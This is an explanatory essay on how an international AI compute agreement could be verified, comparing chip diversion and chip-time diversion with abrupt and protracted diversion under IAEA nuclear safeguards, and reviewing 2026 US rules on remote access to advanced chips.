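# Counting AI chips and counting chip-hours: two ways compute can be diverted from an agreement

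## Chips, chip-hours and what a compute agreement would count

A compute agreement limits how much computing power its parties may assemble for artificial intelligence (AI), or what they may do with it. In most proposals, the parties are states. The most capable AI models are produced in data centres with many thousands of specialised processors, and these data centres are harder to hide than data or code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, considered other things that inspectors might track and found them less suitable, because electricity has too many other uses, and stored data and algorithms take up too little space.

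Suppose a party has reported one data centre to the other parties, with 100,000 processors of a standard grade. (The site and all its figures are illustrative.) An inspector finds 95,000. Nobody outside the operator's circle knows where the other 5,000 are or what they are being used for.

Suppose instead that all 100,000 chips are in their racks, but 5% of the time the operator uses them for a training run that it leaves out of its reports. An inspector who only counted chips would find nothing wrong.

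The processors are a stock, an amount that exists at a given moment, while the work they do is a flow, an amount that accumulates over a period. A delivery firm can likewise lose a van or lose some of its use. A thief can steal the van, or an employee can take it out for private jobs at night and return it before dawn. The firm can detect the theft by counting its vans each morning, but it needs odometer readings to detect the night jobs, and it can take those only from vans still in the yard. The thief has the use of the van for as long as it runs, whereas the owner can end the night jobs by locking the gate, though the use already taken can't be recovered.

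### The units and how they fit together

An AI chip is a specialised data-centre processor used to train large models and then to run them for users. Training is the long computation that sets a model's internal numbers, and running the finished model is called inference. Chips differ widely in speed, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one NVIDIA H100, which performs about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. A chip four times as fast counts as four H100-equivalents.

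The unit measures only peak speed. US export officials use a similar unit, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak rate by the number of bits in each operand. UA.News' *US prepares AI chip licensing for foreign data centers* reports an estimate that 12 million TPP corresponds to about 750 H100s or 750 H200s, although the newer H200 has far more memory and does many jobs faster.

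A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. Chip-time is the use of chips over time: one chip working for one hour is a chip-hour. No chip sustains its peak rate on real work, because it spends part of each second waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Utilisation is the share of the theoretical peak that a workload turns into useful operations. The four quantities combine in one identity:

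operations done = chips × time × peak rate × utilisation

Over a 90-day quarter, or 2,160 hours, the example site's 100,000 chips supply 216 million chip-hours. One chip-hour on an H100 is 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP at peak, so at an assumed utilisation of 40% the site does about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in the quarter. The 5,000 missing chips, if they run somewhere else for the whole quarter at the same utilisation, supply 10.8 million chip-hours, or about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The unreported run on 5% of the full site's time uses the same amount. The operator could divert that 5% by assigning 5,000 chips to secret work all quarter, or the entire site for four and a half days.

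Outsiders can count chips, measure time and look up the peak rate on a specification sheet. Utilisation is harder for them to establish because it depends on the software and on how well the chips exchange data, and the operator knows it much better than any visitor does. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable utilisation for a given workload and cluster among the open research problems. An agreement that sets its limits in chip-hours avoids this problem, but it lets a skilled team do more computation than a less skilled one under the same limit, because the skilled team gets more FLOP from each chip-hour. Limits in FLOP treat both teams alike but require an estimate of utilisation.

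### Who declares, and who checks

Research on the subject borrows two terms from computer security: the Prover, which must show that it complies, and the Verifier, which checks. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) applies them to AI training, where the Prover might be a company and the Verifier its own government, or the two might be rival states. The paper assumes that the Prover may gain from cheating but will cheat only if it can still look compliant. Verification can deter such a Prover by raising the odds of exposure, but it does little to deter a state that is ready to leave the agreement openly.

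Checking starts from what the Prover declares, or reports, to the Verifier. In the scheme of Baker and colleagues, organisations declare which large collections of AI chips they own, and separately what they use them for. Declarations of use would include model weights (the internal numbers of a trained model), training data and code. These are an AI company's most valuable secrets, so the Prover would submit them through technology that lets the Verifier run agreed tests without seeing the contents. Declarations of ownership are less sensitive. Their main danger is that an enemy might use them as a list of targets, but the paper points out that a similar risk did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear bases were. A record of which chips exist is therefore probably easier to negotiate than a record of how they are used.

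### Three rules, and what each one limits

A cap on chips owned limits each party's stock to, say, 100,000 H100-equivalents. The unreported run in the full hall does not break the cap, since it adds no chips. The disappearance of 5,000 chips does not break it either, as long as the party still owns 100,000 in all. The party breaks the cap when the operator fills the empty racks with new chips and does not disclose the old ones, which brings the true total to 105,000. A cap on ownership therefore needs a duty to report where the chips are.

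Some recent proposals go further and would restrict which chips may exist. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, describe a "hardwired pause" of perhaps ten years, in which factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and make only chips suited to inference. This would largely replace a rule about how chips are used, though not at first, because the training-capable chips already in data centres would take time to retire. Members of the same group argue in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that going well beyond today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and that an evader would have to convince the world throughout that the chips were doing inference. The argument has force, but it depends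 on what the chips are doing, which a count of chips cannot establish.

A cap on the size of a training run is a rule about how chips are used. Shavit considers limits on the total chip-hours or total compute that go into one model. Because the cap applies to each run, the Verifier has to know which of a site's chip-hours went into the same run, as well as their total. The 10.8 million diverted chip-hours could be one run of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP or ten runs a tenth of that size. Whether a run of either size breaks the cap depends on where the parties set it.

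A ban on certain uses restricts the kind of work rather than the amount. The parties might forbid frontier models trained on weapons data, or halt work on a model whose risks they judge unmanageable. But amounts still matter for checking compliance. Baker and colleagues limit their methods to large-scale compute use, meaning what thousands of high-end chips can do over several months. They think a rule about 90% of a frontier model's training data can be verified, but a rule about all of it may not be, because a cheat could break it with a small amount of computing. Each diversion at the example site amounts to 5,000 chips for three months, which is within their scope. A forbidden job that needs fifty chips for a week is far outside it. Whatever rule the parties choose, they need to set an amount that the checks are meant to catch, much as nuclear inspectors use the "significant quantity",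 roughly the material for one bomb.

### Four things to verify

Baker and colleagues divide the whole task into four subgoals:

- **1A:** the declared uses are accurate, so that the Prover really did the training, inference or other work it reports.
- **1B:** the declared uses, taken as accurate, obey the rules.
- **2A:** the declared data centres do no large-scale work beyond what the Prover has declared.
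- **2B:** the Prover has no undeclared large collection of chips, whether in one place or scattered.

All large-scale use complies if every declaration is true, every declared use is permitted, and no large-scale use is undeclared. The 5,000 missing chips are a failure under 2B, even if the operator has only moved them to a locked room in the same building, because the paper counts hidden clusters inside known data centres under 2B. The unreported run on chips that never left their racks is a failure under 2A. If the operator had declared those hours as ordinary inference, the failure would fall under 1A.

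A Prover who wants to cheat will look for the subgoal with the lowest chance of detection, so the whole arrangement is about as strong as its weakest part. Baker and colleagues note an exception, in which a Prover might remove 2,500 chips and divert 2.5% of the remaining chip-hours, gaining nearly the same 10.8 million chip-hours through two violations of half the size. Their remedy is to halve the threshold for each subgoal. This makes verification harder, because most checks rely on sampling and approximation, and smaller violations are harder to distinguish from statistical noise.

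Few of the tools for these jobs exist in a form that rivals could trust. The RAND working paper, which draws on published work and 18 expert interviews and has not been formally peer reviewed, concludes that states could eventually check all four subgoals, but that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* is more hopeful on one point. It lists the amount of compute, and its division between training and inference, among the properties that auditors could verify now or soon, though between states that do not trust each other, the hardware would first have to become able to detect tampering. The experts it cites disagree about whether verification built into the hardware can work between states at all, with views ranging from feasible in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

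### Where things stood at the end of November 2026

No international agreement in force appears to limit either the chips a state may hold or the hours it may run them. According to Nautilus, the United States and China have both refused so far to slow AI through regulation. In September 2026 they set up a regular dialogue on AI, or "super intelligence" as the Trump administration calls it (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes official wording from both capitals that describes an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The quoted passages don't mention chips or computing power. The incident channel was still not working by the middle of November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain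 accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. This is a loose rule about how AI is used. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement contains it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump also said that he and Xi both wanted at least minimal safeguards for AI, but the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, citing an NBC interview, says they had not discussed definitions. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes for a G20 compact in 2027 that would include independent verification,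 according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. So far he has set out principles but has not named a quantity to count.

The closest thing to a count is a unilateral US measure. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that on 16 November the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese firms rent remotely. According to UA.News, the planned rule would require licences for chips bound for data centres above 12 million TPP if those centres can serve companies from China or other restricted countries. The rule aims to control use, but its threshold measures capacity. The example site would have about 130 times the threshold capacity whether its chips ran for an hour a week or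 around the clock.

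## Abrupt and protracted diversion in nuclear safeguards

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have compared declared amounts of nuclear material with the amounts they find since the early 1960s. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons undertake not to acquire them and accept the agency's checks, called safeguards, on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines diversion in these states as the removal of nuclear material from peaceful activities to make nuclear weapons or other explosive devices, or "for purposes unknown". Removing material for no known purpose therefore counts as diversion even if inspectors find no evidence of weapons work.

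### Balancing the books

Each account covers one "material balance area", a plant or part of a plant where staff can determine how much nuclear material enters or leaves in each transfer and how much is inside. The operator keeps a ledger for the area, starting from the last measured stock, adding every receipt and subtracting every shipment. The running total is the book inventory. Usually once a year, the operator also measures everything on hand to get the physical inventory.

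The difference between the two is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

Receipts here include every increase in material, such as plutonium that forms inside a reactor, and shipments include every decrease, such as radioactive decay and measured waste. Suppose an area starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships 120 kg. Its book inventory is then 180 kg. If the operator measures 178 kg, the MUF is 2 kg. A positive MUF is an apparent loss, and a negative MUF is an apparent gain.

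The IAEA independently checks the operator's figures. Its inspectors compare the plant's records with the state's reports, measure a random sample of the items, and use seals and cameras to monitor material between visits.

Nuclear material accounts often fail to balance even when nobody has diverted material. Weighing, sampling and chemical analysis all have errors, and some material, called hold-up, stays in pipes, filters and vessels, where staff can only estimate it. In 1969, staff at a US plutonium facility flushed and inspected the vessels, sumps and catch basins to try to explain a shortfall of more than 40 kg. They recovered less than a tenth of the missing amount.

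So the operator also calculates how large the MUF could be through measurement error alone, by combining the errors in all four terms of the formula into one standard deviation. A MUF within two or three standard deviations of zero gives inspectors no statistical reason to infer a loss. The IAEA lists the standard deviation it expects for each type of plant, as a percentage of the material, based on operating experience in the 1970s. It is 0.2% for a uranium enrichment plant, 1% for a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel, and 25% for a separate nuclear waste store.

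### Counting items and measuring bulk material

At most reactors and fuel stores, the nuclear material stays inside sealed objects such as fuel assemblies, the bundles of rods that go into a reactor core. The IAEA calls these places item facilities. Inspectors count the objects, read their identification marks and check that nobody has opened them. The material unaccounted for (MUF) should be exactly zero, and any other figure needs an explanation, even if the cause is a clerical mistake.

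Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, cites an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study in which one spent assembly from a common type of power reactor yields about 5 kg of plutonium. Two missing assemblies would therefore contain about 10 kg, more than the IAEA's benchmark for one bomb. In a store of a thousand assemblies, that is 0.2% of the stock, but a correct count would still reveal the loss.

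A diverter can try to hide missing assemblies from the count by replacing them with dummies or by borrowing real ones from another site during the inspection. Inspectors therefore also take radiation readings, which should reveal a dummy without nuclear material, and compare shipments between sites.

In a bulk handling facility, the material is a liquid, gas or powder, or comes in small pieces, such as fuel pellets, that are not individually identified. These facilities include conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication and reprocessing plants. The IAEA expects them to report some material unaccounted for (MUF), and treats the amount as suspicious when it is too large for the plant's measurement error to explain.

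### How much, and how soon

The IAEA measures the size of loss inspectors look for in significant quantities. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material at which the agency can no longer rule out that a state could build a bomb. It allows for losses during manufacture and differs from a critical mass, which is the least material that can sustain a chain reaction. The current value for plutonium is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, it is 25 kg of that isotope.

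They also need to know how quickly they must detect a diversion. The IAEA estimates a conversion time for each form of material, which is how long a state would need to turn it into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimates assume that the state has already built the necessary plants, tested the processes and made the weapon's other components. Detection time is how long the agency has to notice a step towards a bomb, and the agency uses it to decide how often to inspect. The 2001 edition of the *Safeguards Glossary* also set fixed goals in months for states where the agency had not yet ruled out hidden nuclear activities. The 2022 edition has no such list, so the last column below comes from the 2001 edition.

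| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, in fresh compounds such as oxide | As above | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, inside irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20%, or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

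In abrupt diversion, a state removes a significant quantity of nuclear material from the declared inventory in a single action. The IAEA says a smaller amount may also count if it is a large part of the inventory. In protracted diversion, a state removes a series of small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over a material balance period, the time between two physical inventories.

Under the agency's 2001 wording, which Cochran reprints, a diversion was abrupt if a significant quantity disappeared in less than a full balance period. A state that took 1 kg of plutonium a week for eight weeks would have met that definition, but its diversion fits the 2022 description of protracted diversion better.

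The IAEA set separate inspection goals for quantity and timeliness. To meet the quantity goal, inspectors had to do enough work to conclude that nobody had diverted a significant quantity over the whole balance period. Only an account of the full period can reveal a series of small removals, since each may be too small to notice. The annual balance would also reveal an abrupt removal at an item facility, but a state that took 8 kg of plutonium metal the day after an inventory could have the bomb parts ready within a fortnight, most of a year before the next inventory. The timeliness goal covers this case by requiring interim checks at intervals that depend on the conversion time. An interim check can be simpler than a full inventory because it only has to confirm that no large amount is missing.

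The IAEA did not always meet these goals. In 2000, inspectors fully met the quantity goal at 88% of the 276 facilities that held plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and the timeliness goal at 85%, according to *A Return to Transparent Safeguards Reporting* (2017), a paper from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute. A missed goal means that inspectors did too little checking to draw the conclusion, and is not in itself evidence of diversion. The IAEA gave more weight to quantity than to timeliness in its overall evaluation. Its report for 2010 no longer distinguished between the two, and its report for 2015 contained no figures on meeting inspection goals.

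### One year at a large reprocessing plant

Reprocessing chemically separates plutonium and uranium from spent reactor fuel. Some commercial plants can treat about 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, and about 1% of that weight is plutonium, so such a plant handles about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, or 1,000 significant quantities. At the IAEA's expected error of 1%, the standard deviation of the annual MUF is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

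Suppose the operator removes 8 kg over the year and inspectors investigate only when the MUF exceeds two standard deviations, or 160 kg. If measurement errors are normally distributed, they would trigger an investigation about 2.3% of the time with no diversion. The diversion would raise that chance to about 2.9%. The operator would have to take 160 kg, enough for 20 bombs by the agency's reckoning, for the chance to reach one half. A lower threshold would catch smaller thefts, but it would also cause more false alarms.

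The operator can hide the 8 kg without falsifying any records, by letting the loss appear in the MUF, where it looks like measurement error. The IAEA calls this diversion into MUF. The operator can instead leave the missing material on the books, so that some containers hold less than their labels state. The MUF then does not change, and inspectors can find the gap only by measuring those containers themselves. A third method is to exaggerate the waste. If the operator records 8 kg more plutonium in discarded sludge than is there, the books balance, and inspectors will not notice unless they check the sludge.

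Cochran, a scientist with the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, concludes that a state with a large commercial plant could divert one significant quantity in about a month without detection, unless someone informed on it. He bases this on shortfalls of 0.5 to 1% of throughput. He estimates that it would take a year at a pilot plant a tenth of the size. The arithmetic is sound for the annual balance, but the estimate does not allow for cameras and seals, which might reveal the removal itself. Operators can also measure and report their stocks almost continuously, which is called near real time accountancy, and statistical tests over many short periods can recover some of the lost sensitivity. These measures make cheating harder, but the plant's measurement errors are still much larger than the amount a cheat needs.

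### Shortfalls at Tokai and Sellafield

In January 2003, the Japanese government announced that the Tokai reprocessing plant had recovered 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than it should have found in the spent fuel. The gap had built up over some 25 years to about 3% of the total, or nearly 26 significant quantities. Part of the problem was that reactor operators have to calculate how much plutonium is in spent fuel, and the first direct measurement comes only after the reprocessing plant has dissolved the fuel. Officials attributed most of the gap to plutonium in liquid waste, radioactive decay and overestimates of what the fuel had contained. Within a few months they had reduced the unexplained part to 59 kg, still more than seven significant quantities. The IAEA did not conclude that anyone had diverted the material.

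At Sellafield in England, the published accounts for 2003–04 showed 29.6 kg of plutonium unaccounted for. The UK Atomic Energy Authority said the figures were within international standards for measurement accuracy and that it had no evidence of a real loss. But THORP, one of the site's reprocessing plants, did lose plutonium in 2004, when a pipe failed and dissolved fuel containing about 160 kg of it leaked into a sealed steel-lined cell. Staff found the leak in April 2005, about eight months after it began, when a discrepancy in the material accounts led them to inspect the cell with a camera.

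A loss of 20 significant quantities went unnoticed for much longer than one month, the IAEA's 2001 goal for detecting the disappearance of separated plutonium, even though the plutonium never left the building and the operator had no reason to hide a leak that was costing it money. The accounts eventually showed that material was missing, but it took a camera to find where it had gone.

### Are the thresholds too lax?

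Critics have disputed both the amounts and the times. Cochran argues that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about one-eighth as large, or about 1 kg for plutonium. His organisation estimates that a 20-kiloton weapon, roughly the yield of the Nagasaki bomb, takes about 6 kg of plutonium for a state with low technical skill and 3 kg for one with high skill. For a one-kiloton weapon, the figures are 3 kg and 1 kg. The US Department of Energy sets its own significant quantity for plutonium at 4 kg, half the IAEA's figure (Moore 2025, *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*).

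Cochran accepts the IAEA's estimate that a state could make bomb parts from metal in 7 to 10 days. He calculates that Los Alamos, the US weapons laboratory, made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less in 1945. He objects to the one-month detection goal because it gives a state enough time to finish the parts before anyone notices. He argues that even weekly inspections would not be enough, because IAEA staff would still have to report to the agency's governing board, and the board to the UN Security Council, before diplomatic pressure could begin. He concludes that states without nuclear weapons should not hold a significant quantity of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, or operate reprocessing or enrichment plants.

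The IAEA defends the figures as guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections. A group of technical advisers proposed them in 1977 as provisional, and the agency accepted them on those terms. They do not imply that a smaller amount is harmless. The assumptions about time are also cautious, since few states would have every plant, process and component ready before they took the material. For each state with a comprehensive agreement, the agency now studies the technically plausible routes to material for a bomb and sets the frequency and thoroughness of its checks accordingly. Under the 2001 rules it could already accept longer detection times in states where it had found no sign of hidden nuclear activity.

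Cost is another reason to keep the figures. Moore estimates that halving the significant quantity for plutonium would require inspections about twice as often, and he describes the agency as chronically underfunded, so member states end up arguing about money when a change is considered. He still thinks the system arguably has a gap if a state can divert enough material for a weapon while staying below the current threshold, and that members should recognise this and keep reassessing it.

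The criticism of the detection times is hard to answer for metal, because the one-month goal was longer than the agency's own conversion time, even assuming that everything else was ready. The criticism of the threshold amounts has less practical effect at the largest plants. At the reprocessing plant in the example, the annual balance misses an 8 kg diversion nearly every time, and lowering the threshold to 4 kg or 1 kg would not improve the measurements. A lower threshold would matter more at item facilities and small stores, where a count can find a single missing object.

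### Material that never enters the books

Abrupt and protracted diversion both start from the declared inventory. A state can also obtain nuclear material without taking any from its accounts, and the IAEA therefore has three objectives in states with comprehensive agreements, which cover all their nuclear material:

- to detect any diversion of declared nuclear material
- to detect any undeclared production or processing of nuclear material at declared facilities
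- to detect any undeclared nuclear material or activities in the state as a whole

The IAEA calls a breach of the second objective misuse, a term that in these states also covers undeclared use of nuclear material at declared sites. In the agency's example, an operator puts undeclared uranium into a safeguarded reactor, irradiates it to make plutonium and removes it. All the reactor's declared fuel is still present, and the accounts balance because they never included the uranium or the plutonium. Misuse is the nearest nuclear counterpart to an unreported training run on declared chips.

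Enrichment plants allow a similar trick. Cochran quotes the nuclear scientist Marvin Miller, who wrote that the IAEA could not then verify a centrifuge plant's enrichment capacity. The operator could understate that capacity, wait until the inspectors had finished their monthly visit, and then enrich undeclared uranium. Inspectors had a good chance of detecting highly enriched uranium, which leaves tiny particles on surfaces near the machines. Extra uranium enriched only to the plant's normal, lower level was much harder to notice because its particles would look like those from declared work. Inspectors would need to know how much the plant could produce, as well as how much it reported, to catch this.

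States argued for years over whether safeguards covered anything beyond what they had declared. *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation* (Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues, 2019), a textbook from the US Brookhaven National Laboratory, traces the dispute to the early 1970s. West Germany and Japan wanted safeguards to cover only declared material. Supporters of this view argued that looking for hidden material would cast doubt on the honesty of states without nuclear weapons and add to their burden. The United States and others replied that the agency could not apply safeguards to "all" nuclear material, as the agreements required, if it looked only at what a state chose to report. The parties first agreed that inspectors should look for undeclared activities at declared plants, but the question of hidden sites stayed open.

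After the 1991 Gulf War, it emerged that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and that the IAEA had failed to detect it. In response, the agency's board approved the additional protocol in 1997, a supplementary agreement under which states report more about their nuclear work and give inspectors access to more places. If a state has both agreements in force and inspectors find no sign of a breach of any of the three objectives, the agency can conclude that all of the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It first drew this conclusion in 1999.

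## Two kinds of compute diversion, and the cases that blur them

No inspectorate for AI chips exists yet, so nobody has had to settle what counts as diverting compute. Two imaginary checks give a workable definition. The first is a perfect count, in which an inspector sees every AI chip the Prover holds, wherever it is, and compares each one with the declared inventory. The second is a perfect record of what every chip in its declared place did in each hour, and for whom, which the inspector compares with the Prover's reports.

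In chip diversion, chips that should be in the declared inventory are somewhere else, or the Prover never entered them. Counting the chips would reveal this. In chip-time diversion, the chips are in their declared places, but they do work that the Prover does not report or reports falsely. A count would miss this, but the record of use would reveal it. At the example site, the 5,000 missing chips are chip diversion, and the secret run on 5% of the site's time is chip-time diversion.

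A real log would also have a gap where a removed chip's entries would have been. The gap would suggest that the chip was gone, but it would not show where the chip was or what it was computing.

In Baker and colleagues' list of subgoals, chip diversion falls under 2B. Chip-time diversion falls under 2A if the work is unreported and under 1A if it is falsely reported.

### The forms each kind can take

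Chips can go missing from the inventory in four ways:

- **Removal:** the operator takes chips out of a declared site and leaves them on the books.
- **Substitution:** the operator puts dummies or dead boards in the racks in place of the chips.
- **False write-off:** the operator reports chips as scrapped and keeps using them elsewhere.
- **Non-entry:** the chips never go on the inventory, because a factory, importer or smuggler delivered them without a report.

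An inspector who visits the declared site has some chance of noticing a removal or a substitution. After a false write-off or non-entry, though, the site has as many chips in its racks as the books list. The imaginary headcount therefore has to cover chips wherever they are.

The operator can divert chip-time in three ways. It can run a job without reporting it, report the job as something else, or let an outsider use the chips over a network and conceal the outsider's identity.

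These leave different traces. An unreported job leaves a gap in the site's total. If the example site supplies 216 million chip-hours in a quarter and a secret run uses 10.8 million of them, the operator has to report those hours as idle or add them to other jobs. A training run reported as inference leaves no gap, because the total is correct and only the job's description is false. When the operator conceals an outside user, the hours and even the type of job may be correct, and only the user's name is false. A check that the hours add up can therefore catch the unreported job but not the other two.

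### Fast and slow diversion of each kind

A Prover can divert chips or chip-time, and can do either abruptly or over a long period. All four combinations are possible at the example site. The reference amount in the table is 200,000 chip-days, which the full site supplies in a two-day weekend. At 40% utilisation, that is about 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

| | Abrupt | Protracted |
|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | 5,000 chips leave within a week and run elsewhere. They supply 200,000 chip-days in 40 days. | About 417 chips leave at the start of each month for a year. They supply 200,000 chip-days in about five months. |
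| **Chip-time** | The operator turns all 100,000 chips to secret work for a weekend. They supply 200,000 chip-days in two days. | The operator skims 2% of the site's hours for a year. The skim reaches 200,000 chip-days in 100 days. |

The order changes over a full year. The seized weekend still yields 200,000 chip-days, while the skim yields 730,000, the monthly thefts about 1 million, and the 5,000 chips removed at once about 1.8 million. The seized weekend provides computing fastest but yields the least over the year, unless the operator repeats it. Four such weekends in a year would yield 800,000 chip-days, more than the skim.

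"Abrupt" also means something different for chips than for plutonium. A state that removes 8 kg of plutonium metal already has the material for a bomb and needs only days to shape it, whereas one that removes 5,000 chips has not yet computed anything with them, so inspectors who notice within a week have lost little. In the case of the seized weekend, though, inspectors who arrive on Monday are too late, because the computation is finished and the chips are back at their declared work.

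### Repairs, idle time and false grades

Chips fail, so any large site has some out of service. Suppose the operator of the example site lists 2,000 chips as under repair. If they are broken, nobody has diverted anything. If they are running in another building, the chip count would find them there, and the case is chip diversion. If they are in their own racks running a secret job, it is chip-time diversion. The operator's records are the same in all three cases. Over a 90-day quarter, 2,000 chips can supply 180,000 chip-days, almost as many as the seized weekend.

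An agreement can deal with this by keeping chips under repair on the inventory, listing their location, and letting inspectors see and test them. The operator might refuse, but Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation, and that the other parties could presume it hides a real violation, as is done in nuclear non-proliferation.

Idle chips do no forbidden work, so idleness is not diversion, but reported idle time makes diversion easier to hide. If the site reports that its chips are idle 10% of the time, that is 21.6 million chip-hours a quarter, twice what the secret run needs. An operator that only has to list the jobs it ran can hide one by leaving it out. If it has to assign every chip-hour to a job, repair or idle time, hiding a job requires a false statement about particular chips at particular times, which an inspector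 can test.

A simple count would not catch an operator who declares a chip as a slower model. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts an NVIDIA H100 at about 15,800 TPP, the US measure of peak speed, and the newer B300 at 54,000, about 3.4 times as much. An operator who listed some 2,070 B300s as H100s would hide as much capacity as 5,000 missing H100s, and the number of chips would still match the declaration. The count therefore has to establish each chip's model as well as its presence. With that addition, declaring the wrong model is a form of chip diversion, because some of the Prover's capacity was never declared. The reported chip-hours would also be wrong, since the operator would report each hour on a B300 as an hour on an H100.

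Identifying the chip model may not be enough either. TPP is calculated from the manufacturer's own performance claims, and a state that makes its own chips could understate their performance. Inspectors would then have to time a test computation on a sample of the chips.

### Approved jobs with forbidden contents, and open withdrawal

Suppose the operator declares a run of 10 million chip-hours to train a translation model. The run uses exactly that many, but the operator has secretly added weapons data to the training set. The chip count and the total hours are both correct, and a record of only job names and durations would show nothing wrong. The perfect record of use also covers what each chip worked on, so it would reveal the data. This case is chip-time diversion through a falsely described job. According to Baker and colleagues, much of the verification problem is the same whatever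 the rule, because the Verifier has to identify which models, data and code the Prover used, and can then run the agreed tests on them.

An operator might declare all the data truthfully and get the parties' approval for a run, only for the finished model to have a dangerous ability that nobody had tested for. This is not diversion, because every chip and every chip-hour went where the operator reported. The fault lies in the rule, and a better record would not have helped. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate problem. Even if a Verifier can establish that a model took fewer than a given number of operations to train, or scored below a given mark on a risk test, somebody still has to show that the limit deals with the danger.

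A state that announces it is leaving the agreement isn't diverting compute either, because it conceals nothing. It keeps its chips, and if it uses the example site for forbidden work, it accumulates its first 200,000 chip-days in two days. The last inventory still has some value, because the other parties know from it how much capacity they now face. A state that suspends inspections but insists it still complies is harder to classify. The other parties can't see what its chips are doing, and they have to decide whether to treat the refusal as evidence of a violation. If they wait for proof of a forbidden run, they may never get it, because the suspended inspections may have been the only way to obtain it.

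### Hours rented to a foreign customer

Renting out computing power is an ordinary business, and the chips stay in place even when the customer is in another country. If the operator reports the customer and the job truthfully, and the rules permit both, nobody has diverted anything. If the operator hides the customer, that is chip-time diversion. A customer can also deceive the operator by renting through a front company, in which case an honest operator files a false report. The agreement has to settle whether the host state is responsible for that report.

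The parties also have to decide which state's limit chip-hours count toward. Suppose the example site rents 20,000 of its chips to a company from another state that is party to the agreement. A chip count in the customer's state finds nothing new, and the host's inventory is complete. If each state's limit covers only chip-hours used in its own territory, the customer's state gets 1.8 million chip-days a quarter that don't count toward its limit.

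This problem has already arisen under US export controls, although they are one country's rules and not an agreement with a Prover and Verifier. Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, a Polish report that relies on The Wall Street Journal, describes how the Shanghai start-up INF Tech gained access to about 2,300 NVIDIA chips by renting servers in Indonesia. US rules barred chips of this type from China. The Indonesian operator reportedly bought them only after it had found its Chinese customer. The chips did not need to enter China, and a perfect count of the Indonesian site would have found them all.

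The legality of such deals was unclear. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, still did not regard cloud computing services as exports in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Cloud companies had operated on that understanding for nearly twenty years.

The position changed on 19 November 2026, when a rule the Commerce Department had announced three days earlier took effect. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that they know will provide a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China. National Law Review counts 22 countries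 in the group, all under US arms embargoes. The reported Indonesian deal, at 32 racks of 72 chips each, would be about seven times the threshold of 12 million TPP above which a licence is required.

The rule also covers chips that reached their data centre lawfully. If the operator later starts to serve restricted customers above the threshold, the bureau treats the change of use as a transfer that requires a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that this applies even when the equipment stays in the same facility with the same operator. US law thus treats a change in who uses the chip-hours as if the chips themselves had moved. Data centres that already served such customers must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or face future export restrictions.

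Much of the rule requires exporters to find out who the user is. An exporter has to collect information on how the data centre screens its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide this information, the exporter is treated as knowing about the forbidden use unless it can resolve the doubt before shipping. This resembles the presumption Baker and colleagues describe for states that refuse to cooperate. The restriction also covers a customer from an unrestricted country if it trains models for a Chinese company.

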